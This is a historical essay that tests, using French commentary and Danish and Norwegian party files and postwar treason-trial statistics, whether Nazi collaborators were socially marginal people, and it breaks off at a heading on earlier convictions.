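# Were Nazi collaborators social misfits? The evidence of party files and postwar trial records

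## The claim that collaborators were marginal people, and how records can test it

Between 1939 and 1945 Nazi Germany occupied or dominated most of continental Europe, and in every occupied country some of the inhabitants worked for it. Historians call this collaboration, a term that covers the mayor who passed on German orders, the builder who poured concrete for German bunkers, the informer, the party activist, and the young man who enlisted in the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, which also recruited foreigners. After the liberation, the restored governments investigated and tried collaborators and shut many of them out of public life, a process known as the purge. A popular explanation at the time, the marginality thesis, was that collaborators came mainly from people who had been poorly integrated into their society before the Germans arrived, such as failures, outsiders, criminals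 and the downwardly mobile.

The claim that collaborators were marginal people concerns their jobs, families, criminal convictions and politics before they collaborated. Historians can check it because party offices, courts and intelligence services recorded such facts about tens of thousands of people.

The claim does not apply equally to everyone who worked with the Germans. Article 3 of the armistice of 22 June 1940 obliged French officials in the German-occupied zone to collaborate with the German military authorities. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government, which sat at Vichy in the unoccupied zone, then made collaboration its policy. Some activists thought the Vichy government timid, gathered in Paris close to the Germans, and called themselves *collaborationnistes* to distinguish themselves from it. Historians have kept the word, using "collaborationist" for someone who chose to join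 a pro-Nazi party, militia or military unit, as distinct from an official or firm that merely worked with the occupier.

The distinction between officials who collaborated and collaborationists does not depend on degrees of guilt. Maurice Papon, a senior official of the Bordeaux prefecture during the war, later became head of the Paris police and a government minister. In 1998 a court convicted him of complicity in crimes against humanity for his part in deporting Jews. Papon was clearly not a misfit, but his career is weak evidence against the marginality thesis, because only a man with a secure place in the state could have collaborated as he did. Collaborationists are a better test because they had to seek out and join an organization.

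### Sartre's collaborator

The best-known statement of the thesis is the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's essay "Qu'est-ce qu'un collaborateur?" ("What Is a Collaborator?"). Sartre, who had spent most of the occupation in Paris, published it in August 1945 and reprinted it in 1949 in the third volume of his collected essays, *Situations*.

Sartre treated collaboration as a normal phenomenon, present in every society like crime and suicide. He described collaborators as "elements poorly assimilated by the indigenous community". Every society, he argued, contains people it has failed to absorb. In ordinary times their disposition to betray stays latent, because they have nothing else to attach themselves to. When a foreign conqueror offers a strong, ready-made order, they attach themselves to it. In *Collaborationist Sociology?*, the sociologist Scambler follows Patrick Baert in finding an echo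 of Émile Durkheim, who explained differences in suicide rates by how firmly people belonged to a family, church or community.

Sartre looked for collaborators on the fringes of parties and professions, and above all among intellectuals who had drifted away from the main political movements. Two of his examples were Marcel Déat, whom the Socialists had expelled in 1933, and Jacques Doriot, whom the Communists had expelled in 1934 and who later founded the Parti Populaire Français (PPF). Sartre thought most recruits were "right-wing anarchists", men who lived at the edge of society while dreaming of an authoritarian one that would take them in. He also thought they had decided long before 1940 to submit to whatever had already happened, which in 1940 was a German victory.

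Sartre wrote that all the workers and almost all the peasants had resisted, and that "most collaborators, it's a fact, came from the bourgeois". *In Defense of Fiction* (Jankowski, 1991) quotes the line as a glibly stated article of faith, and Sartre offered no figures for it. The line is also hard to reconcile with his description of collaborators as marginal, because a bourgeois is by most measures near the centre of society. The two claims are compatible only if "marginal" means badly attached to one's own milieu, whatever its rank, as with a journalist whom other journalists ignore or a deputy without a party. The popular version of the thesis, in which collaborators were thugs and layabouts, predicts the opposite class pattern.

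Sartre's essay also portrays collaborators as abnormal. The literary scholar Fraunhofer, in *Gender and the Abject in Sartre*, identifies its vocabulary of illness, disintegration and waste, and its portrait of collaborators as weak, effeminate or homosexual men with no real links to the France of their day. She argues that Sartre hid fascism's French roots by making it seem foreign and pathological. Because she studies his rhetoric, her essay is good evidence of what he meant by a collaborator, but it provides no evidence of who the collaborators were.

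The argument can also become circular. If the disposition is latent until an occupier brings it out, then a person's collaboration becomes the proof that he was badly integrated, and no collaborator could count against the theory. Historians can avoid this by measuring integration separately, using facts recorded before the person joined or facts they can date to before then.

### Aron's two kinds of collaborator

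The sociologist Raymond Aron had tried before Sartre, his former classmate at the École normale supérieure, an elite Paris college. Aron left for Britain in June 1940 and edited the journal *La France libre* in London. His anonymous monthly column drew on French, German and Swiss newspapers and on conversations with people who had recently left France. Over several years, he sorted prominent collaborators into two categories.

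Integral collaborators embraced the German cause openly. Aron called them *transfuges*, a word for soldiers who desert to the enemy and, by extension, for people who change milieu. In his account, they had defected from socialism, from the pacifism and internationalism of the 1920s, or from romantic politics, and were "traitors to their ideas as well as to their country". He often returned to Déat, who, like him, had started out at the École normale and done research under the sociologist Célestin Bouglé. Déat moved from intellectual socialism to appeasement in 1938 and to Nazism after the defeat, reasoning that a German-run continental economy would deliver central planning. The historian Simon Epstein later traced similar conversions among other French pacifists, some of whom had spoken at rallies against antisemitism before the war.

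Aron's opportunists, by contrast, kept their old convictions, usually conservative or reactionary, and worked with the Germans to advance their careers while waiting to see who would win. They included senior officers, politicians of the fallen Third Republic and people from every level of the bourgeoisie. One of his examples was Pétain's minister of justice. Aron found no single profession that predisposed people to opportunism.

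This evidence only partly supports the marginality thesis. Aron's opportunists were well-placed men, and he explained their collaboration by ambition. His integral collaborators, who correspond to the collaborationists, had broken with a political family, which is much narrower than having failed in life. Déat had sat in parliament and in government before the war. Aron and Sartre also do not count as independent witnesses, because after the liberation Aron gave Sartre a volume of the journal that included an article on these categories. Sartre reviewed fifty issues of the journal in January 1945, months before his own essay appeared. Both men wrote about leaders and writers whose names were in the newspapers, and neither could know who the ordinary party members were.

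### A convenient belief, and a shortage of evidence

The thesis was useful to the people who took power in 1944 and 1945. In the Gaullist and resistance account, as Jankowski puts it, collaborators high and low were "a handful of miscreants" in an otherwise united France. If they had never really belonged to the nation, then the nation had not collaborated. The resistance could speak for the whole country, and a government could punish a limited number of people while keeping most of its civil servants, policemen and employers at work. The left had its own version, which cleared the workers of collaboration. The idea lasted. Fraunhofer cites the French prime minister Lionel Jospin, who denied at the time of Papon's trial that France bore any guilt, on the ground that Vichy had been the negation of France. Outside France, the foreign officers of the Waffen-SS acquired a similar reputation,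 which historians have called the "myth of the volunteers".

For decades nobody could tell whether the convenient belief that collaborators were marginal people was true. Resisters published a flood of memoirs, while ordinary collaborators had every reason to keep quiet. Jankowski notes that the journal of the French committee for the history of the war published its first full issue on collaboration in 1973, after seven on the Resistance. A year later Louis Malle's film *Lacombe, Lucien* offered a large public a rival explanation. Its hero is a young peasant whom the Resistance turns away. A punctured tyre leaves him outside the headquarters of some Gestapo auxiliaries after curfew, and he ends up working for them. Critics were outraged at the suggestion that chance could make someone a collaborator. Only records of actual people could settle whether it did, and from the 1970s historians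 gained access to some of these records, including the files of the courts that tried collaborators and of the Vichy police who had arrested resisters.

### Five claims inside one word

"Marginal" has been doing several jobs at once, and the records can only test them one at a time.

- Low class position means that collaborators were poorer or less skilled than their neighbours. Occupation is the usual measure, and most files give it.
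- Downward mobility means that they had dropped below the position of their parents or of their own earlier life. Such a person is *déclassé*. A single entry for occupation cannot show this, since it takes two points in time, such as a father's trade and a son's.
- A criminal record means convictions from before the person joined. Thefts and assaults committed in German service do not count, because they may be a result of collaborating.
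- Mental abnormality means a disorder or defect of personality that a doctor could have found without knowing what the person did in the war.
- Weak social or political ties means few bonds to family, workplace, church, association or party, or a break with them. This is the closest to what Sartre meant, and the hardest to find on a form.

A person can fit one item on the list and none of the others. Déat was an academically brilliant former minister without a mainstream party. Doriot had risen from metalworker to mayor of the industrial town of Saint-Denis before the Communists expelled him. A bankrupt shopkeeper's son who works as an office clerk, sings in the parish choir and has never been arrested is only *déclassé*. Evidence that collaborators were often out of work therefore does little to show whether they were also criminals or mentally ill, and writers who infer one from another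 are claiming more than they have shown.

Descriptions of collaborators as abnormal need particular care, because the people who wrote them knew whom they were describing. Jankowski compares two examples. In May 1943 gendarmes in southern France arrested a group of young men hiding in an abandoned farmhouse to escape the STO, the compulsory labour service that sent French workers to Germany. The gendarmes described them as passive, fearful, easily led and, in one case, almost illiterate. In 1945 a court-appointed psychologist examined a drifter from Marseille who had joined the PPF to escape the same labour service, and judged him weak and short-sighted. The two accounts are nearly interchangeable, yet the men in the farmhouse belonged to the world of the early Resistance. The similarity suggests that the psychologist's report reflects the way officials wrote about poor young men in trouble,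 which makes it weak evidence that collaborators were marginal people.

### What each kind of record leaves out

Four kinds of record carry most of the evidence, and each has its own gap.

- A party's own files list people as they joined, before anyone knew who would win, but they contain nobody who served the Germans without taking out a membership.
- Court files give the fullest life stories, but only for people whom the authorities identified, caught alive and chose to pursue.
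- Intelligence lists can include people who never faced a judge, but they usually hold little about a person's background and nothing about anyone the informants missed.
- SS personnel files follow a recruit's career in detail, but they leave out most of those whom the SS rejected and everyone who collaborated in some other way.

Such gaps produce selection bias, the distortion that arises when some members are more likely than others to enter the records. The size of the gap depends on the law as well as on luck. France, for instance, set up civic chambers to impose *indignité nationale*, a penalty that stripped people of civic rights. Taking part in a collaborationist organisation was enough to incur it. An examination text from ENS Paris-Saclay (2019) describes these chambers' archives as full of women who had joined such groups. A historian who read only the files of courts that tried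 more serious acts would find far fewer of them.

### Measuring over-representation

Suppose that 45 per cent of a party's members were unskilled labourers. The figure means nothing until one knows how many labourers there were to recruit. The representation ratio supplies the comparison:

representation ratio = a group's share of the members ÷ its share of the comparable population

The ratio is 1 when a group's share of the party equals its share of the population. Take an imaginary town with 10,000 adult men, 3,000 of them labourers, and a party branch of 200 men, 90 of them labourers. Labourers make up 45 per cent of the branch and 30 per cent of the town's men, so their ratio is 45 ÷ 30, or 1.5, which means they are over-represented by half. Yet 110 of the 200 members had some other occupation, and 2,910 of the 3,000 labourers never joined. A ratio above 1 therefore does not show that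 the party's members came "mainly" from that group, and it is a poor guide to whether any one labourer would join.

The ratio also depends on the population used for comparison. Suppose all 200 members were under thirty, and labourers made up 45 per cent of the town's men under thirty, because many leave the building sites for better work later on. The labourers' ratio falls to 1 when members are compared with men of their own age. The party seemed to attract the poor, but the high share of labourers reflects its members' youth.

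Sex matters in the same way. Women made up 23.7 per cent of the members of collaborationist movements in the Seine department, which included Paris, according to ENS Paris-Saclay. If 8 per cent of all men and 2 per cent of all women had a criminal conviction, the rate would be 5 per cent in a population split evenly between the sexes and 6.6 per cent in a movement with the Seine's mix. The movement's rate would be 1.3 times as high even if its members were no more likely to have a conviction than other people of their sex.

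Region can distort the comparison even more. In the 1930s about a third of the French workforce was in agriculture. If a party recruited only in cities, it would have no farmers, and urban occupations would on average make up about 1.5 times as large a share of its members as of the national workforce, simply because of where the party held its meetings.

The comparison group has to match the party members in age, sex and region, but not in the traits that the marginality thesis says set them apart. A historian who compared unemployed members only with unemployed neighbours, for example, could not tell whether members were more likely to be unemployed, as the thesis predicts.

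## Denmark: the Nazi party's own files compared with the men convicted in court

Two large sets of records survive on the Danes who sided with Germany. The main Danish Nazi party, the DNSAP, kept a form for each person who joined, and the postwar courts kept files on the roughly 13,500 people they convicted of treason. The collaborators in the two sets look different, largely because they are different people. Fewer than a third of the convicted men were Danish Nazis, and the courts convicted only about one in ten of the country's male Nazis.

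Germany occupied Denmark on 9 April 1940 but worked through the existing Danish government until August 1943. A cavalry captain named Lembcke had founded the Danish Nazi party, the DNSAP, in 1930 with a programme translated almost directly from Hitler's. Frits Clausen replaced him in 1933. Clausen was a doctor from South Jutland, a border region that had been German until 1920. The party won three of the 149 seats in parliament in both 1939 and 1943. The Germans were getting the cooperation they needed from the government and never put Clausen in power.

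### A seized archive and a list of half the members

On 4 May 1945, the day the German forces in Denmark surrendered, members of the resistance seized the party's offices and sealed off their contents. They probably copied names from the card indexes while guarding the offices, because an illegal printed list of members, known as the Bovrup book, came out in 1946. The book and the party's archive are both named after Bovrup, the South Jutland village where Clausen lived.

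Djursaa (1980), in *Who were the Danish Nazis?*, reports that the list, long thought complete, held only about half of the party's members. Nobody knows why the other names were left out, so nobody can correct for the selection bias. Two students at Copenhagen University, Knud Brix and Erik Hansen, had used the list in 1947 for the first sociological study of the members. Djursaa checked their results against a card index that a government department had sorted by occupation after the war, and concluded that their study was unreliable.

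The archive moved several times before the police handed it to the Danish State Archives in 1955. Djursaa drew a 10 per cent random sample from the original application forms, the most complete series in the archive. She then looked up each person in the party's other files, which covered cancelled memberships, leadership posts and reasons for leaving. Taking every tenth form would have been quicker, but halfway through the work she discovered that the party had for some years issued membership numbers to its regions in blocks, which could have skewed a sample taken at regular intervals.

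The party's files are least complete for the early years. Lembcke seems to have taken the membership lists with him when he lost the leadership, so most members from 1930 to 1933 appear only if they filled in a new form for Clausen. Anyone who joined early and soon lost interest is likely to be missing. From 1934 onwards the gaps are very small.

Djursaa also collected information on previous criminal convictions but dropped it after finding it unreliable in a pilot study. Applicants had an obvious reason to keep quiet about a prison sentence. The party's files therefore cannot show whether its members were unusually criminal, one of the main claims of the marginality thesis. The files are much more promising on social ties. Djursaa coded each member's trade union, clubs, honorary posts and previous party, and whether he had a telephone. Those entries come close to what Sartre meant by being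 well or badly integrated, but her 1980 report gives no results for them.

### Who joined the party, and who left it

About 40,000 people, or 1 per cent of the population, passed through the DNSAP in fifteen years. It had only about 5,000 members at the end of 1939. Membership rose fast after the Germans arrived, peaked at about 21,500 in March 1943 and fell to about 12,500 by the end of the war.

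The members were young, though less so as time went on. In 1935 people aged 21 to 25 made up 21 per cent of the party and 11 per cent of the population, a representation ratio of 1.9. By 1945 the ratio for that age group had dropped to about 1.4, and the youngest members, aged 15 to 20, had gone from over-represented to under-represented. This was because the core of the membership was ageing while young people came and went, not because recruits were getting older. Women made up 21 per cent of the membership over the whole period, but their share grew from about 10 per cent in the early 1930s to about 30 per cent at the end.

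Recruitment also shifted from the countryside to the towns. Rural areas supplied 60 per cent of recruits in 1931–33, 20 per cent in 1940–41 and 10 per cent in the last two years. The share from Copenhagen and its suburbs rose from 5 per cent to a peak of 39 per cent in 1940–41. Danes working in Germany were hardly present among recruits in the later 1930s but made up 23 per cent of those who joined in 1942–43.

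Djursaa saw little remarkable in the party's overall class distribution, but found that members from higher classes tended to join earlier. By the end of 1940, 85 per cent of the "lower upper class" people who ever joined had done so. The figure was 72 per cent for the upper middle class, 63 per cent for the lower middle class, 57 per cent for the upper working class and 50 per cent for the middle working class. Copenhagen's election results fit this pattern. In 1935 the party did better in well-to-do conservative districts and was insignificant in working-class ones, but by 1943 the difference had disappeared. A study of Vidkun Quisling's party in Norway had also found that people of higher status joined first.

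The 85 per cent figure may rest on very few forms. Djursaa took her classes from a scale by the sociologist Kaare Svalastoga, on which the "lower upper class" numbered about 7,000 people in all Denmark. Had the party recruited them in proportion to their numbers, her sample of some 4,000 forms would have contained only about ten. The steady trend across the larger classes is better evidence than the figure for this small group. The cut-off date also falls almost nine months into the occupation, so "early" members can include people who joined after the Germans arrived.

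Djursaa called her results preliminary. Her class figures lack a comparison with the Danish population, so they cannot show which classes were over- or under-represented in the party. She gives a fuller account in a chapter written with the historian Henning Poulsen and in a 1981 book, which Rasmussen's *Die dänischen Nationalsozialisten in Nordschleswig* (2004) uses for a map of the Nazi vote. The 1980 figures do rule out the idea that people at the bottom of society founded the party.

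About 67 per cent of members had left before the party was dissolved in May 1945. Around 80 per cent of salaried employees and 75 per cent of people in trade left, against just under 60 per cent of farming people, housewives and students. In the capital 76 per cent left, and in the countryside 55 per cent. People with an employer or customers to offend may have had more to lose by staying. A historian who had only the index of members at the dissolution would undercount clerks, shopkeepers and Copenhageners. Some of the people on the forms were not collaborators. A farmer who joined in 1934 and resigned in 1938, for example, had left before the occupation began.

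### What the courts punished

The courts applied a retroactive treason law that parliament passed within a month of the liberation. It set a minimum sentence of four years, restored the death penalty and took away civil rights. Ordinary membership of the DNSAP was not a crime, but the law punished the party's top leaders for helping the Germans. It also punished specific acts, such as German military service, police work for the occupier, informing and propaganda. A separate law, passed in August 1945, covered the more serious cases of doing business with the Germans.

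*Retsopgøret med landssvigerne* (1958), a report by the state statistics office, Det Statistiske Departement, counts 12,877 men and 644 women convicted by the courts. More than half of the men, 6,930, were convicted only of German war service, and many of them had never gone to war. Young and middle-aged men of South Jutland's German minority had joined the Zeitfreiwillige, a corps that trained them in their spare time to resist an Allied invasion. Men born in South Jutland made up 26 per cent of the convicted but less than 5 per cent of the male population.

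*Fra Fronten til Fængslet* (Klüwer 2015) examines how the courts treated Danes who had served in the German forces. It uses 700 city-court judgments, about half on men in the Waffen-SS and half on men in the army, navy or air force. From each judgment, which summarised the case in two to five pages, Klüwer recorded the sentence length and some twenty other facts, including the man's age, occupation, earlier convictions, party membership, rank, front and stated motive. He then tested which of these facts were associated with heavier sentences.

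Older accounts explained the sentences by the public mood, and the early cases give this some support. The first man sentenced, on 12 July 1945, got the full four years for volunteering for the German air force in 1942. Eight days later a judge acquitted three volunteers from the Eastern Front because they had enlisted with a Danish authority's approval. The government had announced in July 1941 that military personnel could join Frikorps Danmark, a volunteer corps for the war against the Soviet Union. The acquittals caused an outcry, and the high court convicted all three. Klüwer still concludes that sentencing was more nuanced than historians had assumed.

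The courts tried the minor cases first, when judges were harshest, because these cases were the easiest to prepare. By the middle of 1946, the courts had dealt with about 72 per cent of the men guilty only of war service. That June, parliament halved the minimum sentence and allowed release on probation, and pardons followed. According to Lyngholm and Lundtofte's *From Revenge to Probation Service*, only 26 per cent of those convicted served their full sentences.

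How the courts got their facts matters more than the length of the sentences for a study of who the collaborators were. A clerk could check a man's birthplace or earlier convictions, but the court usually learned about his motives and service from the man himself. He had good reason to say that he had been unemployed, had wanted adventure and had only driven a supply lorry. Klüwer warns that such statements are doubtful, although judges often had no other evidence.

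### Three populations of convicted men

The fullest description of the convicted men comes from the criminologist Christiansen's survey of 5,107 men, *Mandlige landssvigere i Danmark under besaettelsen* (1950). He followed it with a longer book in 1955. *Kriminologi* (1971), a textbook he wrote with Hurwitz, summarises the results and scales them up to all 11,763 men convicted of offences other than business dealings.

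It divides these men by their relation to Germany. The German minority supplied 2,777 of them, Danish Nazis 3,379, and Danes who were neither 5,607. Almost half of the convicted men therefore had no national or party tie to the occupier. Relative to the size of each group, the order is reversed. The courts convicted 25.4 per cent of the minority's men over 14, 10.2 per cent of male Danish Nazis and 0.4 per cent of other Danish men. The representation ratio is about 31 for the minority and about 12 for the Nazis, both far higher than for any social trait in the Danish records.

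The groups also differed sharply in background. The table shows the percentage of men in each group who fit each description. It divides the men who were in neither group by the date they entered German service.

| | German minority | Danish Nazis | Others, 1940–43 | Others, 1944–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the sample | 361 | 859 | 670 | 1,077 |
| Born outside marriage | 4 | 11 | 15 | 18 |
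| Parents separated or divorced | 2 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Unskilled worker | 6 | 17 | 26 | 33 |
| Unemployed when recruited | 13 | 25 | 34 | 51 |
| Gained over 70 kroner a week | 22 | 24 | 20 | 43 |
| Earlier conviction | 7 | 14 | 25 | 32 |

The figures rise from left to right in nearly every row. The men of the German minority look like settled country people. Among the non-Nazi Danes who entered German service in the last year and a half of the war, half were unemployed at the time and a third already had a conviction. Of the groups in Denmark, these late recruits come closest to the popular image of the collaborator as a social misfit.

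The table has no column for ordinary Danish men, so most of its lines show only how the groups differ from one another. Convictions can be roughly compared with a 1959 estimate, cited by Hurwitz and Christiansen, that 7.2 per cent of living Danish men had a criminal conviction, with at least 12 per cent in the towns and at most 4 per cent in the country. The minority's conviction rate is about the same as the national figure, the Nazis' is about twice as high and the other men's about four times as high. Compared with townsmen alone, the Nazis' rate is about 1.2 times as high and the other men's about 2.4 times. The other men were clearly more criminal than their neighbours on either comparison, but whether the Nazis were depends on where they lived.

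A common summary of Christiansen's findings therefore does not describe the largest group of convicted men. According to Klüwer, the 1955 book surprised many readers by concluding that the traitors were no more stupid or criminal than the rest of the population. That may be true of the German minority and, at a stretch, of the Nazis.

Det Statistiske Departement found that 12 per cent of all the convicted men had a previous sentence, while Christiansen's groups, weighted by size, give about 20 per cent with an earlier conviction. The department counted only custodial sentences under the criminal code, and left out any that a man had finished serving more than ten years earlier if he had stayed out of trouble since. Both figures are far below the 42 per cent of native-born men sentenced for ordinary crimes in 1946 who had a previous sentence by the department's definition.

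Of the 1,527 men with a previous sentence, 53 per cent had stolen and another 31 per cent had committed fraud, embezzlement or some other property offence. Less than 8 per cent had committed a violent crime, or about 120 of the nearly 13,000 collaborators, though a few collaborators later became notorious for murder and torture.

### Guards, soldiers, informers and businessmen

Nazis and non-Nazis tended to enter different kinds of German service. Guard duty, in uniform and usually armed, was the most common choice for men who were neither Nazis nor members of the minority, accounting for 46 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent of the Nazis. Four out of five of the guards who served abroad, mostly with the German construction service Organisation Todt, came from outside both groups. Three-quarters of the propagandists were Nazis. The numbers of non-Nazi and Nazi soldiers were closer,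 at 1,575 and 1,058.

Informers were the most likely to have a previous sentence. Of the men convicted only of informing, 27 per cent had one, compared with 10 per cent of those convicted only of war service. Men who had served only in the German-run police after September 1944, when the Germans interned the Danish police, were the least likely to have one, at under 6 per cent. But a third of these men were under 21 when they began, and had had little time to acquire a record.

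Christiansen's table leaves out the most respectable offenders, the 1,114 men convicted only of improper business with the Germans. These men were older, and almost 40 per cent of them were independent craftsmen, manufacturers or traders, compared with under 7 per cent of men guilty only of war service. Leaving them out makes sense if the question is who joined a German force, but it makes the convicted as a whole look poorer than they were. Occupation is also an unreliable measure here, because the department did not know it for 22 per cent of the men.

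### A psychiatrist in the prison camps

When the trials began in 1945, many Danes thought the traitors were mostly psychopaths and people of low intelligence. In *Psykiatrisk Undersøgelse af mandlige Landssvigere i Danmark*, Mortensson tested this by examining 255 men drawn by lot from Christiansen's survey. He interviewed them in three prisons and camps, and also had their case summaries, hospital information and psychological test results.

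Mortensson classed 21 of the men, or 8 per cent, as having a serious defect of character, roughly what psychiatrists then called psychopathy. Seven had low intelligence and eleven were markedly immature. Another 110 had a milder peculiarity of character, and 105 had no abnormality. Only six had ever been in a mental hospital or psychiatric ward. He concluded that the men were probably no more abnormal than an average population and far more normal than ordinary prisoners, and that their crime was mainly a social problem.

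The conclusion is plausible, but his evidence is thin. He examined no comparison group of law-abiding Danes, so "probably" rests on his clinical judgment. He also classed 59 per cent of the people examined as odd in some way, so his scheme does not separate the normal from the abnormal very well. As he noted, psychiatric examinations before the trials had kept the mentally handicapped out of prison. His sample also left out the Zeitfreiwillige, the men sentenced to death and the members of the terrorist gangs, whose cases the courts heard late. The informers stood out here too. Of the 31 he saw, nine of them referred by the prisons, only seven showed no abnormality.

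His case notes show that some men joined with little planning. One man set out for Jutland to look for a job but boarded a train that stopped at Ringsted, on the other side of the country. In a restaurant there he met members of the Schalburg Corps, a Danish force that worked closely with the Germans, and he stayed and joined. Another man joined the same corps to win back his wife, who had moved into its barracks. The first was drifting between jobs and the second was deeply depressed, so both were in some trouble, but either might have stayed out of the records if events that week had gone slightly differently.

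### Why the two pictures differ

Part of the difference comes from what each group offered. DNSAP members paid a subscription and, as the occupation went on, lost friends, while men who guarded building sites earned wages. This helps explain why the party drew people with political convictions from most classes and the guard units drew the unemployed. Because the courts saw far more guards than party officials, trials gave a poorer and rougher impression of collaborators. The Nazis in Christiansen's table do not represent the whole party, since they are the tenth of its men who went on to commit a crime for the Germans.

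The date of joining explains more of the difference. The party grew fastest in 1940 and 1941, whereas over 60 per cent of the men in Christiansen's last two columns entered German service in 1944 or 1945. In each set of records, later recruits came from lower down the social scale. If the courts had tried only people who joined in 1940, the two sets might have looked much more alike.

Christiansen explained the pattern by what he called group resistance, meaning the disapproval that people around a man openly express when he breaks a norm. Many ordinary people break a norm when resistance is weak, but when it is strong, the few who do tend either to feel the disapproval less than others or to be under some special pressure. Serving Germany was close to a duty in the German minority, tolerable among Danish Nazis, and shameful among everyone else, increasingly so each year as the resistance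 movement won support. Across these three groups, in that order, convictions become less frequent and social problems more frequent, as the theory predicts. Hurwitz and Christiansen add two Swedish studies in which mental abnormality was more common among female and rural offenders, who came from groups in which crime was rare.

On this view, whether collaborators were socially marginal depends on how much disapproval they had to overcome, so the same act could attract a respected farmer in one village and a homeless thief in the next. The theory also makes sense of the men who enlisted in 1941 with what looked like the government's approval.

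However, the statistics office's monthly counts show that the number of new collaborators rose as disapproval hardened. It should have fallen if disapproval were the main force at work. Leaving aside men born in South Jutland, an average of about 80 men a month committed their first act of treason in 1942, and about 300 a month between January and mid-September 1944. The Germans were by then hiring guards against sabotage and building up police units, and they paid well. The share of non-Nazi recruits who gained more than 70 kroner a week rose from 20 to 43 per cent. Rising disapproval and rising wages would both have filled the later units with poor men, and Christiansen's table does not distinguish their effects.

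The same caution applies to the party. Its later recruits included far fewer country people than its earlier ones, and thousands of Danes working in Germany, most of whom had presumably gone there for the wages. Either change could have lowered the average status of new members even if their neighbours' attitude had stayed the same. Separating these effects would require comparing men of the same age, district and trade who joined in different years. Djursaa's coding of every member's occupation, birth date and home district would make that comparison possible.

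## Norway: a country that made party membership itself a crime

Norway's exile government decided during the war that belonging to Vidkun Quisling's party, Nasjonal Samling (NS), was treason in itself. The Norwegian authorities therefore dealt with most of the party's members, whereas Danish courts convicted only about one in ten of Denmark's male Nazis. After the liberation the Norwegian police investigated people who had only signed a membership form as well as informers and soldiers. About three-quarters of those who belonged to NS at some point during the occupation appear in the official treason statistics. These record sex, age, district and earlier convictions, but not occupation, which matters most for testing the marginality thesis.

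### How joining became treason

Quisling founded NS in 1933, and it never won a seat in parliament. Germany invaded Norway on 9 April 1940, the government fled to London, and in September the occupiers banned every party except NS.

The exile government could not call parliament, so it made law by decree. In October 1941 it gave the courts power to strip traitors of their civil rights for life. On 22 January 1942 it made NS membership a crime, arguing that the party's conduct since the invasion had turned it into a "party of traitors". Resistance lawyers drafted most of a third decree, issued in December 1944 (Seemann 2019, *Citizen Outcasts*). They feared lynchings after the liberation and hoped the promise of severe punishment would prevent them.

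Norway set a lower threshold for treason than any other occupied country in western Europe, according to *Intended Pariahs* (Vaale and Borge, 2024). The government meant to punish party members collectively, including those who had been completely passive. The penal code of 1902 required a careful assessment of each defendant's intent, but the authorities made only a summary one in most of the roughly 30,000 trials of passive members. Though hard on the defendants, this is useful to historians because a Norwegian's chance of entering the records depended far less than a Dane's on what he had done for the Germans.

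### Three-quarters of the party

By Seemann's count, the authorities investigated up to 3.2 per cent of Norway's population for treason. That figure overstates the number of collaborators, because prosecutors dropped about 37,000 of the roughly 93,000 cases for lack of evidence. The most complete account of the remaining cases is *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954), by Norway's central statistics bureau, Statistisk Sentralbyrå. It covers 51,384 people whom the authorities considered guilty. Of these, 46,085 received a sentence or accepted a penalty without trial, and prosecutors let the other 5,299 go unpunished.

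The bureau estimated that a little over 45,000 of the guilty had been members of NS. Judging by the party's card index, somewhat over 60,000 people were members at some point during the occupation, so the statistics include about three in four of them.

The missing quarter includes a disproportionate number of teenagers and people who soon changed their minds about joining. Prosecutors generally spared passive members who had left by 1 February 1942, the day Quisling became head of a government under German control. They also spared ordinary members of the youth organisation who were still under 18 or had resigned by that age, and later dropped cases against people born in 1927 or after. The statistics also leave out the dead, including men killed in German service. A historian could fill some of these gaps from the party's surviving membership register, which Digitalarkivet's *Nasjonal Samling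 (NS) Riksøkonomiavdelingen* lists by surname.

### The people the courts sentenced

The table counts each sentenced person once, under the most serious offence.

| Most serious offence | Men | Women | Men under 25 when they offended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding the enemy or attacking the constitution (penal code) | 5,001 | 90 | 25 |
| Active collaboration | 9,859 | 2,852 | 27 |
| Improper business with the enemy | 2,811 | 544 | 7 |
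| Supporting NS | 1,999 | 939 | 9 |
| Membership only | 10,266 | 11,631 | 11 |
| All, including 93 people sentenced only for other crimes | 30,002 | 16,083 | 18 |

The top two rows differ mainly in severity. An informer who deserved over three years in prison normally came under the penal code, and one who deserved less came under the treason act, as a case of active collaboration.

Membership was the only offence of 48 per cent of those sentenced and of 72 per cent of the women, so most of these women would not appear in the court records if Norway had punished only acts, as Denmark did. This explains much of why women made up 35 per cent of those sentenced in Norway but less than 5 per cent of those convicted in Denmark. Without the membership-only cases, the Norwegian share falls to 18 per cent. Women also made up about 35 per cent of the NS members in the statistics, a much larger share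 than in the Danish party.

There were fewer truly passive members than the "membership only" figure in the table suggests. Some people in this category had received more than six months in prison, which puzzled the bureau, so the chief prosecutor's office looked up a number of their cases. Many of these people had been very active. They had made propaganda, led local branches, trained with weapons, stood guard or joined in raids, but the forms sent to the bureau had left this out.

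Of the people guilty of improper business with the Germans, 70 per cent had never belonged to the Norwegian Nazi party (NS), compared with 24 per cent of those guilty of active collaboration under the treason act. Sartre's theory is a poor fit for contractors who only wanted the work.

Violence was rare among ordinary members. Of the 40,129 people guilty of membership under the treason act, 777 (1.9 per cent) had also committed another crime in the same years, and only 62 of these were violent criminals. Among the 5,135 people who came under the penal code, almost a quarter had committed another crime, and 120 of them had killed someone. Many of these crimes were part of their service to the Germans, such as informing on someone who was then imprisoned, so they are not evidence that these people had been criminals before.

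### Older party members and younger soldiers

Four out of five of the sentenced men were at least 25 when they offended. Statistisk Sentralbyrå had planned a detailed age breakdown but abandoned it after the chief prosecutor's office checked about 300 cases of supposed offenders under 18. The bureau had miscalculated many of the ages because its forms often gave only the date an offence began. It then published three broad age groups and compared them with ordinary criminals, not with the Norwegian population. Because the authorities had also dropped many cases against the young, nobody can tell from these figures whether young people were over-represented in NS.

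The men who volunteered to fight for Germany were clearly younger than the other party members. By May 1944 about 9,000 Norwegians had applied and the Germans had accepted about 5,000. Recruiters wanted more, and *On Norwegian Soil* describes their success as limited. Of the 676 Norwegians recorded in a count of deaths in German service, 18 per cent were under 20 and another 46 per cent were between 20 and 24. The dead may have been younger than the survivors, since young men tend to serve in the units that do the fighting. Even so, the age gap is too wide for the volunteers to represent the party as a whole. The courts at first sentenced these volunteers to between four and ten years. They later took a more lenient view of the men's motives and youth, and the government reduced more than 300 of the early sentences.

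### Earlier convictions

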